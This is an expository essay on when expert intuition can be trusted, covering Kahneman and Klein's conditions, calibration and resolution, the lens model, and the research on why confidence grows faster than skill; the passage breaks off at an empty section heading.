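# When expert intuition knows its own limits

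## What is an expert intuition, and what would it mean for it to know its limits?

An expert intuition is a judgment that comes quickly to an experienced person who could not name the cues behind it. For example, a nurse may look at a newborn and think the child is ill, or a chess master may glance at a position and see the move. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1940s, and for much of that time they disagreed about how far to trust them. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had spent their careers on opposite sides of the argument when they set out what they agreed on in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that intuition deserves trust where the environment is regular and the expert has had a real opportunity to learn it, and that the expert's feeling of certainty is an unreliable sign that a judgment is right.

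The feeling matters because people act on it. During the Gulf War, Michael Riley, an officer on the British warship HMS Gloucester, saw a radar blip that looked identical to those of American warplanes returning to their carrier. He correctly took it for a Silkworm missile, and within about a minute his call had led to its destruction. Connors, in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*, recounts what experts found when they replayed the tapes. Riley believed he had noticed the object moving faster than a jet, but nobody could have worked out its speed from so little data. The blip differed because the missile was flying lower than the planes, and so took longer to emerge from the clutter that the land produced on the screen. It first showed clearly further out to sea, which made it look fast.

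So Riley made a correct judgment but gave a mistaken account of it. He was also sure enough to stake lives on it. This one success doesn't show whether anyone else on the ship should have treated his certainty as evidence. Had the blip been a returning jet, he might have felt just as certain, and the ship would have killed an ally. Finding out would require a record of many such calls, including how sure he was when he made each one.

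### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's 1992 definition, from *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, that intuition "is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Simon's example is a gourmet cook whose friends ask how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers at once, then adds that she has no system and goes by experience. Simon thought her remark a fair summary of the scientific theory. People recognise a friend in the same way, without being able to describe the face well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Simon also thought the process simple enough to program as a large store of if-then rules, such as one that suggests a diagnosis when certain symptoms appear.

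The definition explains Riley's case. A cue can guide someone's judgment even if they are wrong about what the cue was. But someone who cannot inspect a cue cannot check whether it is a good one. A false recognition can feel, for a moment, exactly like a true one, as when someone waves at a stranger they have mistaken for a friend.

Checking an intuition takes a different kind of thinking from having one. Psychologists often call automatic, nearly effortless processes System 1 and deliberate ones, such as multiplying 17 by 24, System 2. Intuitions come from System 1. Kahneman and Klein place self-monitoring in System 2 and point out that it suffers when a person is busy with another demanding task, as people making urgent decisions normally are. The two systems do work together. A chess master analyses at length in a tournament but moves almost wholly by recognition when playing many weaker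 opponents at once, and Simon judged the fast play only a little weaker.

### Being right, and knowing when

"Knowing one's limits" can mean several things, and studies of experts often measure only one of them. Accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, when a well-calibrated person is 70% confident in her judgments, about 70% of them are correct. Resolution is how much more confident a person is in her correct judgments than in her incorrect ones.

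Suppose four physicians each name the most likely cause of fever in the same twenty patients and say how confident they are in each judgment. The figures are invented, though Boyd's pattern follows an example that *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) uses to make the same distinction. The fifth column gives the chance that a physician made a randomly chosen right judgment with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A figure of 50% means no resolution.

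| Physician | Confidence stated | Right out of 20 | Average confidence | Right judgment carries more confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 60% every time | 12 | 60% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Boyd | 90% on the 12 right, 80% on the 8 wrong | 12 | 86% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Cole | 90% on ten (9 right), 30% on ten (3 right) | 12 | 60% | 81% | 0.15 |
| Dunn | 90% every time | 18 | 90% | 50% | 0.09 |

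Ames is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help a colleague decide which patients need a second look. Boyd is badly overconfident: her average confidence is 86%, but only 60% of her diagnoses are correct. Her ratings would still be very useful to a colleague who had studied her record, because every diagnosis she rated at 80% was wrong. Cole is calibrated and can usually tell her correct diagnoses from her wrong ones. Dunn is the best diagnostician of the four but has no idea which two of her twenty diagnoses are wrong.

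The last column shows why a single score for the quality of someone's confidence can mislead. To get a Brier score, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the judgment was right or 0 if it was wrong, square the result, and average over all the judgments. Lower is better. The score breaks down into O + C − R:

- O is the share right multiplied by the share wrong, which depends on accuracy alone.
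- C is the average squared gap between each level of confidence and the share of judgments at that level that were right. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated person.
- R is the average squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall. It rewards sorting, whatever numbers the person puts on the piles.

For Cole that gives 0.24 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.15. For Boyd it gives 0.24 + 0.26 − 0.24 = 0.26, so her very poor calibration cancels out the best sorting in the group. Dunn gets the best score with an R of zero, only because she is so often right.

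Which of these properties matters depends on how the expert's confidence will be used. A hospital deciding how much to discount a physician's stated certainty across cases needs to know the physician's calibration. Riley's commander, who had a minute to decide about a single blip, needed resolution to judge whether this was one of the calls Riley gets right.

Accuracy limits resolution. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who performs at chance on a task with two possible answers. Half the answers are right, but only by luck, so the person has no way to distinguish them from the wrong ones. The same person could still be perfectly calibrated by saying "50%" every time. Someone who predicts coin tosses can therefore know her limits in the sense of knowing how little her guesses are worth, but she can never know which guess to bet on. Accuracy also complicates measurement. Rahnev (2025)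 examined the available measures of people's ability to tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones and found that many depend strongly on how well people do the task. Researchers who compare experts with easy jobs to experts with hard ones can therefore mistake the difficulty of the job for poor self-knowledge.

A fourth ability is estimating one's overall skill. Researchers often ask people only how good they are at something, or how many answers they think they got right. Ames and Cole could both correctly reply "twelve", even though Cole could point to most of her likely mistakes and Ames could not point to any. It is also hard to tell why a reply is wrong. As Fleming and Lau explain, a person who overrates her memory may be unable to notice its failures, or may just be reluctant to give herself a low mark.

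Experiments suggest that people's overall confidence can reflect how well they perform even when their confidence in single judgments does not. In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, Otomo and Kawachi (2026) had 26 people look for a higher-contrast patch among six striped ones, 600 times each. Participants rated their confidence before or after looking, for single trials or for runs of five. Those with higher average confidence tended to do better, whichever way they gave the ratings. But the confidence that a person stated beforehand did not reliably track which of that person's own trials went well, while confidence stated afterwards did. Participants had little to base the early ratings on, since they had not yet seen the display, so this result does not count heavily against them. Still, it shows that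 a correlation between confidence and performance across people does not prove that any one of them can tell her correct judgments from her mistakes.

*Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* also found the opposite pattern among some 3,400 people. Their item-by-item confidence was related to their accuracy on the task, but their overall self-ratings were not (a correlation of 0.03). The participants worked at different levels of difficulty, which may have hidden some real differences in skill. Feedback can also easily change overall estimates. In the experiments of *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, researchers praised people more often in some blocks of trials and criticized them more often in others. People's estimates of their own performance rose and fell accordingly, by a large margin, but their performance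 did not change. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, acknowledges that psychologists know little about how confidence in single judgments builds up into a general view of one's own ability.

### Two research traditions

Researchers disagreed about expert intuition partly because they started in different places. Those who admired it started with chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. William Chase and Simon later estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight. Klein came to similar conclusions in the 1980s from interviews with fire commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action and found that it was enough. The approach became a movement after a failure by experts in 1988, when the American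 cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress, and in 1989 some thirty researchers who studied decisions in natural settings met to compare findings. They called their field naturalistic decision making. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, writes that it starts in the field, with the strategies people use when time is short and goals are vague, rather than with a formal model from which to measure departures.

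The sceptical side goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about twenty comparisons of human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas were more accurate in almost every one. Kahneman read Meehl's book the following year. In 1969 he and Amos Tversky ran the first study in what became the heuristics and biases approach, the study of the mental short cuts, or heuristics, that people use instead of calculating and the systematic errors that result. They asked statistically sophisticated researchers, including two authors of statistics textbooks, how many participants various experiments would need. The researchers knew the relevant rules but relied on intuition, and their answers were poor.

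The two groups also judge experts' accuracy against different standards, so some of their disagreement isn't about facts. Researchers in naturalistic decision making usually identify experts by the opinion of their colleagues and measure others against the best practitioners. The other group prefers to compare professionals with a model that makes the best possible use of the same information. As Kahneman and Klein observe, an experienced clinician can easily outperform a novice yet do worse than the model.

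### The officer candidates

Kahneman had a personal reason to find Meehl convincing. As a young psychologist doing his national service in the Israeli army, he helped assess candidates for officer training. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight strangers, wearing no insignia of rank, had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. The log could not touch the ground or the wall, the men could not touch the wall, and any slip meant starting again. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who sulked when the group rejected his idea, and who blamed a comrade for a failure. After several such tests, they graded each man's leadership. They rarely felt any doubt when they judged that one candidate would never make it, another was mediocre but would manage, and a third would be a star.

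Every few months the assessors learned how their forecasts compared with the judgments of the commanders at the officer-training school. The forecasts were only slightly better than blind guesses, which depressed the assessors for a while. Then the next batch of candidates arrived, the men picked up the log, and within minutes the assessors again felt that they were seeing each man's true nature. The statistics had no effect on how they evaluated new candidates and very little on how confident they were. Their persistent confidence reminded Kahneman of a visual illusion, which still looks real to someone who knows it is false, and he named it the illusion of validity.

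Unlike most professionals, the assessors regularly received figures on their own performance, and they believed them. Their overall self-assessment was therefore about right, since they knew that their forecasts had little value. But their calibration was terrible, because this knowledge did not affect their confidence in individual forecasts. Kahneman does not report whether the candidates he felt surest about did any better than the others, but with forecasts so close to guesswork, there was little room for a difference.

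## Under what conditions do Kahneman and Klein say intuition can be trusted?

The assessors of officer candidates felt sure of forecasts that were little better than guesses, so certainty cannot be what makes a fire commander's judgment trustworthy. Kahneman and Klein looked instead at the setting in which a person makes judgments and how the person learned to make them there. They start from Simon's definition of intuition as recognition.

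### From recognition to two conditions

If intuition is recognition, the situation must contain a cue that is associated with the outcome, and the person must have had a chance to learn that connection. The expert need not be able to name the cue, but a researcher could in principle identify it.

The first condition is that the environment has what Kahneman and Klein call high validity, meaning that there are stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and later events or the results of possible actions. A burning building very probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and a baby with an infection probably shows some sign of it before the obvious symptoms. Share prices lack this kind of validity, because if public information could predict how a particular stock will do, traders would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it.

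The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn, through prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed depends on the task. Chess masters are supposed to need about 10,000 hours, while a child needs far fewer than thousands of examples to tell cats from dogs. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that researchers got the 10,000-hour figure by counting the past practice of people who had already become experts, so it may describe the gifted better than the average learner. Some chess players have become grandmasters in 3,000 hours. More hours of the same work also eventually stop helping, as with a doctor who sees only elementary cases.

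Some of this practice can be second-hand. Fire commanders imagine fires and talk about them with colleagues, and medical students study what others learned from thousands of patients before they treat any themselves. But long experience in a job doesn't guarantee experience of the case at hand. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. These firefighters may have known a great deal about fires, but they had never had the opportunity to learn about a fire of that kind.

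Kahneman and Klein treat both conditions, valid cues and good feedback, as necessary, because without them an intuition is correct only by luck. They also come close to calling the conditions sufficient, writing that when both are met, people with enough talent will eventually develop skill.

### Why a valid environment can still be uncertain

A skilled person can still be wrong in a high-validity environment. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game because good players get better at picking favourable bets, even though many of those bets lose. Suppose a player must put in $50 to stay in a hand, and will win $150 if her cards hold up, which happens 40% of the time. She should stay in because she gains $30 on average (0.4 × 150 − 0.6 × 50), even though she will lose three times out of five.

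The example also shows that one condition can hold without the other. The player can learn almost nothing from the result of one hand about whether she judged well. Her winnings vary so much that she would need about 43 hands like this one before her expected average gain was twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for ruling out luck. So in a game of chance, "unequivocal" feedback can only come from many judgments taken together. A poker player can collect them in a few weeks. In warfare, Kahneman and Klein's other example of an environment with high validity and a lot of uncertainty, few generals fight enough similar battles to get such feedback.

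### One claim about skill, another about confidence

The two conditions concern skill. An observer can use them to judge where to expect accurate intuitions, but they don't establish whether an accurate person can tell her good judgments from her bad ones. Kahneman and Klein also distrust confidence, but that is a separate claim.

Part of Kahneman and Klein's case against relying on confidence is that a listener may not know whether the speaker is an expert. They repeat the saying that true experts know when they don't know, but add that non-experts certainly lack this awareness. A listener who can't tell whether someone is an expert therefore shouldn't go by how sure that person sounds. That is good advice, but it doesn't show that a real expert's confidence is uninformative. For the broader claim that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, Kahneman and Klein rely on earlier research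 in which the correlation between the two was not consistently high.

Kahneman and Klein don't claim that the conditions which produce skill also produce confidence that tracks it, though some evidence points that way. When meteorologists in one well-known study gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, and Larrick and Feiler report nearly perfect calibration among experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses. All these people regularly put odds on their judgments and then see what happens, so they can use the outcomes to correct their confidence as well as their predictions. A nurse whom nobody asks for a probability may get excellent feedback on her diagnoses but none on how sure she was. An expert can also be well calibrated without having resolution, as the invented physician Ames was.

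### Which professions have real experts?

The psychologist James Shanteau had asked much the same question about skill seventeen years earlier. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that competence depends on five things: knowledge of the field, the psychological traits associated with experts, cognitive skills, good decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. Researchers had neglected the last of these, the task. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found them flawed. Cognitive scientists had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter does not change, and found experts better than novices in nearly everything. Shanteau thought both groups were right about the experts they had studied.

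Shanteau drew up two lists of occupations from published evidence. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts had shown real expertise. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts had done poorly despite their experience. He then looked for features of the work that separated the two lists.

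| Experts tend to do well where | Experts tend to do badly where |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on what they are looking at |
| problems are fairly predictable | problems are less predictable |
| tasks repeat | each task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
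| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| problems break down into parts | problems resist being broken down |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |

Predictability, repetition and feedback are recognisably the conditions that Kahneman and Klein later settled on, and they credit the earlier work. The definition of intuition as recognition requires these three features, so they had a reason to keep them and drop most of the others. A comparison of about twenty occupations can't show by itself which features matter, because the features tend to occur together. Work on physical objects, for example, is usually also repetitive and open to measurement.

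Job titles are also only a rough guide to skill. Soil judges are on the good list, but Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, describes a study in which expert soil judges considered materials that were irrelevant to the distinctions they were trying to make. They may have been ruling out possibilities that come up often in their other work, or they may have done it out of habit. Insurance analysts are also on the good list, but Bolger says life insurance underwriters lack useful feedback because claims usually arrive many years after their decisions.

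### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth, another psychologist whose work Kahneman and Klein drew on, focused on feedback, and in 2001 he distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. In a kind environment, people get clear, prompt and accurate information about how their judgments turned out. A tennis player who tries a drop shot, for example, sees at once whether it worked. In a wicked environment, the feedback is missing, late or misleading. It misled an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions of typhoid came true because he spread the disease with his unwashed hands.

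Kindness and validity are different properties. A roulette wheel gives perfect feedback within a minute, but a fair wheel has no pattern to learn. The physician's patients surely showed real early signs of typhoid, but he kept learning the wrong lesson because his own examination made his guesses come true.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, later gave the distinction a more general form. People acquire information in one setting and use it in another. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches closely and wicked if it doesn't, even if all the feedback was prompt and true. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, explains the forms that a mismatch can take. What a person can learn from may cover only part of what she must judge, or it may include all of that and more. The two may also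 overlap partially or not at all.

Suppose a specialist has only seen patients referred by other doctors, and a certain headache in her clinic often means a tumour. If she moves to a general practice, the same headache will nearly always be harmless, because her past patients were a small and unusual part of the population she now judges. A general practitioner who moves to the specialist clinic has the reverse problem and may be too relaxed. Neither doctor received false feedback, and both could have been excellent in their old jobs.

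The framework also helps determine who or what is to blame for an error. Hogarth and colleagues say that any error in a kind environment comes from the person, who must have combined good information badly, while an error in a wicked one may come from the task. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applies this to the Chernobyl disaster. Anatoly Dyatlov, who was in charge of the control room that night, later asked how the operators could have compensated for design errors they did not know about. Even flawless use of their experience would have misled them. The rule about blame only works for mistakes about the odds, though, because someone who correctly puts a coin toss at 50% and then calls it wrong has made no error.

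### The lens model

Egon Brunswik's lens model, which is much older than the lists and labels, puts a number on how much each condition matters, which they do not. Brunswik developed it from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, originally to describe how people perceive objects. As Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, cues stand like a lens between a person and something the person cannot observe directly. The cues are linked to the true state of the world on one side and to the person's judgment on the other, and accurate judgment requires the two sets of links to match.

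Kenneth Hammond first applied the model to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond compared these estimates with the patients' scores on a standard intelligence test. The median correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

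To find out where such a figure comes from, a researcher fits two formulas. Each is a weighted sum of the same cues. One predicts the outcome (here, the measured IQ) and the other predicts what the judge will say. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Accuracy is the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes.
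- Re is the predictability of the environment: the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs is the person's consistency: the correlation between her judgments and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
- G is matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 when the person weights the cues just as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge makes good use of something that the formulas miss, such as an unrecorded cue or a special combination of cues.

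Suppose first that C is zero. A judge in a regular environment, with Re = 0.9, Rs = 0.9 and perfect matching (G = 1), has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. A second judge works where the cues are poor, with Re = 0.2, Rs = 0.7 and G = 0.8, so her accuracy is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.11. Since Re multiplies the other two terms, no amount of talent or practice with those cues could raise her accuracy above 0.2.

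Replacing the second judge with a formula that imitates her raises accuracy from 0.11 to 0.16, a gain of over 40%. The formula weights the cues exactly as she does, so G stays at 0.8, but it always gives the same answer to the same case, so Rs rises to 1. The same substitution raises the first judge's accuracy from 0.81 to 0.90, a gain of 11%. Kahneman and Klein accordingly recommend formulas where cues are weak, since people struggle both to detect weak regularities and to apply them consistently. But an accuracy of 0.16 is still poor, because consistency doesn't make the cues more predictive.

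The formula also leaves out the second half of the equation. If our second judge has a C of 0.1, because she sometimes notices something that isn't on the list, her accuracy rises by 0.07 to 0.18, and she is more accurate than the formula that imitates her. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts a person's movements from his habits but doesn't account for a broken leg. In most studies the formula is still more accurate. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies and found that models of judges were more accurate overall than the judges. One of the exceptions was a study in which ten clinical experts estimated IQs from Rorschach results and were more accurate than the models of themselves by between 0.14 and 0.17.

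### Does the evidence fit the two conditions?

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model figures for 259 judgment tasks, most of them in laboratories. The averages were 0.55 for accuracy, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs, 0.81 for G and 0.05 for C. As the account predicts, people were more accurate where the environment was more predictable (correlation 0.40). But predictability was almost unrelated to how well people weighted the cues (−0.01) or how consistent they were (0.08). The version published the next year, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks and also reports similar cognitive performance in noisy and predictable settings.

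This qualifies the claim that skill cannot develop in irregular environments. In the laboratory, people seem to have learned about as much in noisy tasks as in regular ones, but to have performed worse in the noisy tasks because the cues were worse. The field results were closer to what Kahneman and Klein describe. Across 45 field settings, people were clearly more consistent where the environment was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52). Kahneman and Klein's claim is about working professionals, so the field studies deserve more weight, although there are far fewer of them.

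The findings on learning are more awkward. People improved with practice, over an average of about 100 trials, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling them the outcome of each case helped. Information about the task, such as how strongly each cue is related to the outcome, did help. The participants they classed as experts were no more accurate than novices, though they were more consistent once the analysis allowed for differences in their tasks.

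The results don't refute the second condition, because a hundred trials in a laboratory are a poor substitute for ten years on a hospital ward, and one outcome in a noisy task is far from unequivocal. But they do suggest that people learn slowly from outcomes alone, and that professionals may have learned much of their skill from teachers and colleagues who told them what to look for.

### Skill in some tasks and not in others

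Three professions were on both of Shanteau's lists: nurses, physicians and auditors. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. The two conditions explain these differences because they apply to tasks, and one job can contain tasks with very different cues and feedback.

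An expert's intuition can be trustworthy on one question but not on another that sounds nearly the same. Larrick and Feiler observe that a financial analyst has plenty of good cues to what a company's shares are worth, including its earnings and the growth of its market. But these cues don't help her predict whether the price will rise next, because other competent analysts have already used them. An analyst who repeatedly hears that her valuations are sound may therefore also feel confident predicting price changes, at which she has no skill.

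Expert skill can fail to transfer even when the logic of a task stays the same. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a problem that was logically identical to one they were good at but lacked the familiar context, and their performance fell sharply. In a study of skin diseases that Larrick and Feiler describe, trainee doctors diagnosed more accurately when they read a list of the visible features before seeing a photograph. Dermatologists and family practitioners did worse with the list, even though it was accurate, than when they looked at the patient's skin in their usual way.

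### What the two authors still disagree about

Fractionated expertise would be less dangerous if experts could sense where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein stress different things here. Klein focuses on people who do one kind of work and sometimes meet a strange case. A good physician may realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Klein considers noticing such anomalies part of being an expert. He also observes that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to give opinions outside their field; a structural engineer, for example, knows that some questions are for a chemical engineer.

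Kahneman has in mind people who apply real knowledge to a task it doesn't fit, like the analyst who moves from valuing a company to picking its stock. People can't tell an intuition that comes from long experience from one that comes from a crude shortcut by how it feels. If the analyst's hunch about next month's price feels like her valuations, she has no reason to stop herself from relying on it.

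Kahneman and Klein reconcile the two views by distinguishing patterns in the world from patterns in the expert's own mind. Experts are good at recognizing patterns in the world, so they can notice an anomaly, which is a break in one. To tell sound intuitions from unsound ones, a person would have to detect patterns in her own mind, and Kahneman and Klein see no sign that even experts are skilled at that.

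The compromise is sensible, but it credits the expert with more self-knowledge than Kahneman's side of it suggests. Suppose a physician sees 100 patients. Ten strike her as odd, and she diagnoses four of those correctly. She gets 81 of the other 90 right. Although her sense of oddness is about the patients, anyone who knew her record could use it to decide which diagnoses to check, so it gives her some resolution. But it would miss most of her mistakes, because nine of the 15 patients she misdiagnosed seemed normal to her. The skyscraper fire may have been a similar case, since a commander who can't see that the heat shielding is gone has no anomaly to notice.

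Klein's other point, about people who decline questions, doesn't depend on an inner signal, because an engineer can know from her training where structural engineering stops. That helps little when the boundary falls within a profession, as it does with auditors and fraud. The evidence for Klein's point is also thin. Kahneman and Klein say only that the experts Klein has studied "seem less susceptible" to overconfidence, perhaps because they run personal risks when they are wrong. The disagreement is also partly temperamental. In the online magazine Edge, Kahneman described Klein as somewhat biased in favour of raw intuition and added that Klein dislikes the word "bias".

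### Is the account circular?

Since confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, Kahneman and Klein advise assessing an intuition by the environment and the judge's history of learning it. This test is circular unless people can tell whether an environment is valid without first checking how well its experts do.

The worry has some basis in the paper. When political experts in Philip Tetlock's research did no better than newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, Kahneman and Klein concluded that the problem was in the environment. Shanteau also sorted the professions by performance before looking for the features of their tasks. Neither step would be a legitimate test of the theory.

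The definition itself, however, covers only the relationship between cues and events, which Re measures, and doesn't mention experts. A researcher can record the cues and outcomes for several hundred past cases, fit a formula and see how well it predicts new ones, without asking any expert for a judgment. Other fields have an independent argument, like the one about traders and public information. Bolger recommends examining the task before judging the people, and lists obstacles such as unique problems, information that changes too fast to process and a lack of objective standards.

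Baseball shows that an environment's validity and its experts' success can differ. Kahneman and Klein cite scouts and managers who had watched players for decades but still gave too much weight to a player's looks and too little to things that mattered. Statistical analysts later found that teams had overvalued speed and undervalued patience and power at the plate. So the environment contained valid cues that its experts were not using, and analysts could discover this because validity is not defined by expert success.

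A formula fitted to few cases will look more accurate than it is. With four worthless cues and 78 patients, chance alone would typically produce an Re of about 0.2, which is why the test on new cases matters. Re can also understate how predictable an environment is, and this error is harder to rule out. Re covers only the cues that somebody thought to record, combined in a simple sum, so a low figure may mean that the researcher missed what the experts were looking at. A high Re on new cases is good evidence that an environment is valid, as is a long record of expert success that luck cannot explain. A low Re or a record of expert failure is much weaker evidence that an environment is not valid.

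The objection applies more strongly to the second condition. Kahneman and Klein write that the scouts had ample opportunities to acquire skill. If so, they are a counterexample to the claim that valid cues and good feedback eventually produce skill. One could reply that the feedback was bad, since a scout may wait years to learn how a teenager turned out and seldom finds out about those whom nobody signed. That may well be true, but someone who looks for faults in the feedback only after experts have failed can defend the theory against any result. To avoid this, a researcher would have to record in advance how many judgments people make, how long they wait for the outcomes and what share they ever see. The researcher would also need a figure for "adequate", which the 2009 paper doesn't give.

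## Why can confidence grow where skill does not?

People often grow confident in a skill even when they rarely learn whether they were right. Police officers get little reliable feedback on their ability to tell when a suspect is lying. Even an officer who follows a case to its verdict may wait years, and the verdict may have little to do with what the suspect said on the day of the arrest. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, note that officers still grow more confident in this ability as they gain experience.

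Prims and Moore looked for a similar pattern in the general population. In their first study, 183 people aged 19 to 78 guessed strangers' weights from photographs and then estimated how well another participant had done. The older people guessed weights no better than the younger ones, but they were more confident in their estimates of the other participant's score. The correlation between age and confidence was weak (0.16), and the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. The pattern also disappeared in later studies when the researchers asked for ranges instead of probabilities. Still, there was no sign that long experience had made people less confident.

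### Evidence that fits together

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, proposed that confidence depends largely on coherence, or how well the pieces of evidence agree with one another and with the conclusion. For example, people are more confident that a student will average a B if they have seen two Bs than if they have seen an A and a C. In the usual statistical model of such predictions, the two forecasts are equally accurate on average.

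Agreement is also worth less when the pieces of evidence overlap. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They explained that scores on one pair were highly correlated, that scores on the other pair were not, and that all four tests predicted grades equally well. People were more confident when they used the correlated pair. But correlated tests largely measure the same thing, so the second one adds little. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the two have a correlation of ρ with each other, then the best combination of them has a correlation with grades of:

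r × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Two unrelated tests that each correlate 0.4 with an outcome have a combined correlation of 0.57 with it. If the tests correlate 0.8 with each other, the combined correlation is only 0.42, hardly better than one test alone. Yet people were more confident when the tests were correlated. An employer who hears three colleagues praise an applicant can make the same mistake if all three got their opinion from one person.

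People also pay more attention to how striking the evidence is than to how much of it there is. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes experiments he ran with the psychologist Dale Griffin. In one, 16 students imagined a coin that lands on one side in three spins out of five, and judged from samples of spins how likely it was that this side was heads. Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters, because each extra head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five more heads than tails give odds of 1.5 to the fifth power, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%, whether the sample is five heads and no tails or 19 heads and 14 tails. The students' median confidence was 92.5% after the five straight heads but only 60% after the 33 spins. Across all the samples, the proportion of heads affected their answers about six times as much as the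 number of spins, on a scale where the two should have counted equally.

Extreme impressions can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Kahneman and Tversky studied experienced officers on the Israeli army's selection board, who predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates for officer training. The officers knew that such predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the results. At a correlation of 0.3, a candidate who seems two standard deviations better than average should get a forecast only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Yet the officers predicted top grades as often as candidates actually earned them. With a correlation that low, many of those predictions had to be wrong. Other studies have found that people are especially confident when they predict outstanding success, where forecasts like these have the largest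 errors.

People also tend to feel more confident in an answer that comes easily. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think of 10. About half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT give the wrong answer, as do about 90% at some less selective ones. The problem doesn't measure confidence directly, but the students who didn't check their answer presumably felt little doubt, since it takes only seconds to see that a 10-cent ball would need a $1.10 bat and bring the total to $1.20. An intuition usually comes to mind as a single answer, so people have no competing answer to make them doubt it.

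### More information, the same accuracy

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published an experiment on how confidence changes as a judge learns more about a case. His 32 judges were eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students, most of them graduates. They read the life history of a young man in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour, attitudes and interests, and said how sure they were of each answer. Every question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

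| What the judges had read so far | Average confidence | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| A few basic facts | 33% | 26% |
| + his childhood | 39% | 23% |
| + his school and college years | 46% | 28% |
| + his army service and later life | 53% | 28% |

The judges were only slightly overconfident at first, apparently because they realised that a few facts told them little. By the end, they expected to get about half the answers right but were still getting little more than a quarter. Each instalment helped them form a coherent picture of the man, but that didn't help them answer the questions. The experiment used a single patient, and only a quarter of the judges were practising clinicians, so it can't show how large the gap between confidence and accuracy is in clinical work generally.

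Feeling knowledgeable about a subject can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Tversky and Chip Heath, 23 students who considered themselves strong in either politics or football, and weak in the other, predicted the winners of football games and of state contests in the 1988 presidential election. They then ranked bets on their own predictions against lotteries with the same stated chance of winning. They preferred to bet on their predictions in their strong subject (which would have won 60% of the time), then on the lotteries (69%), and last on their predictions in their weak subject (64%). Feeling knowledgeable led these self-described experts to prefer the worst of the three bets.

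### Feedback from one's own decisions

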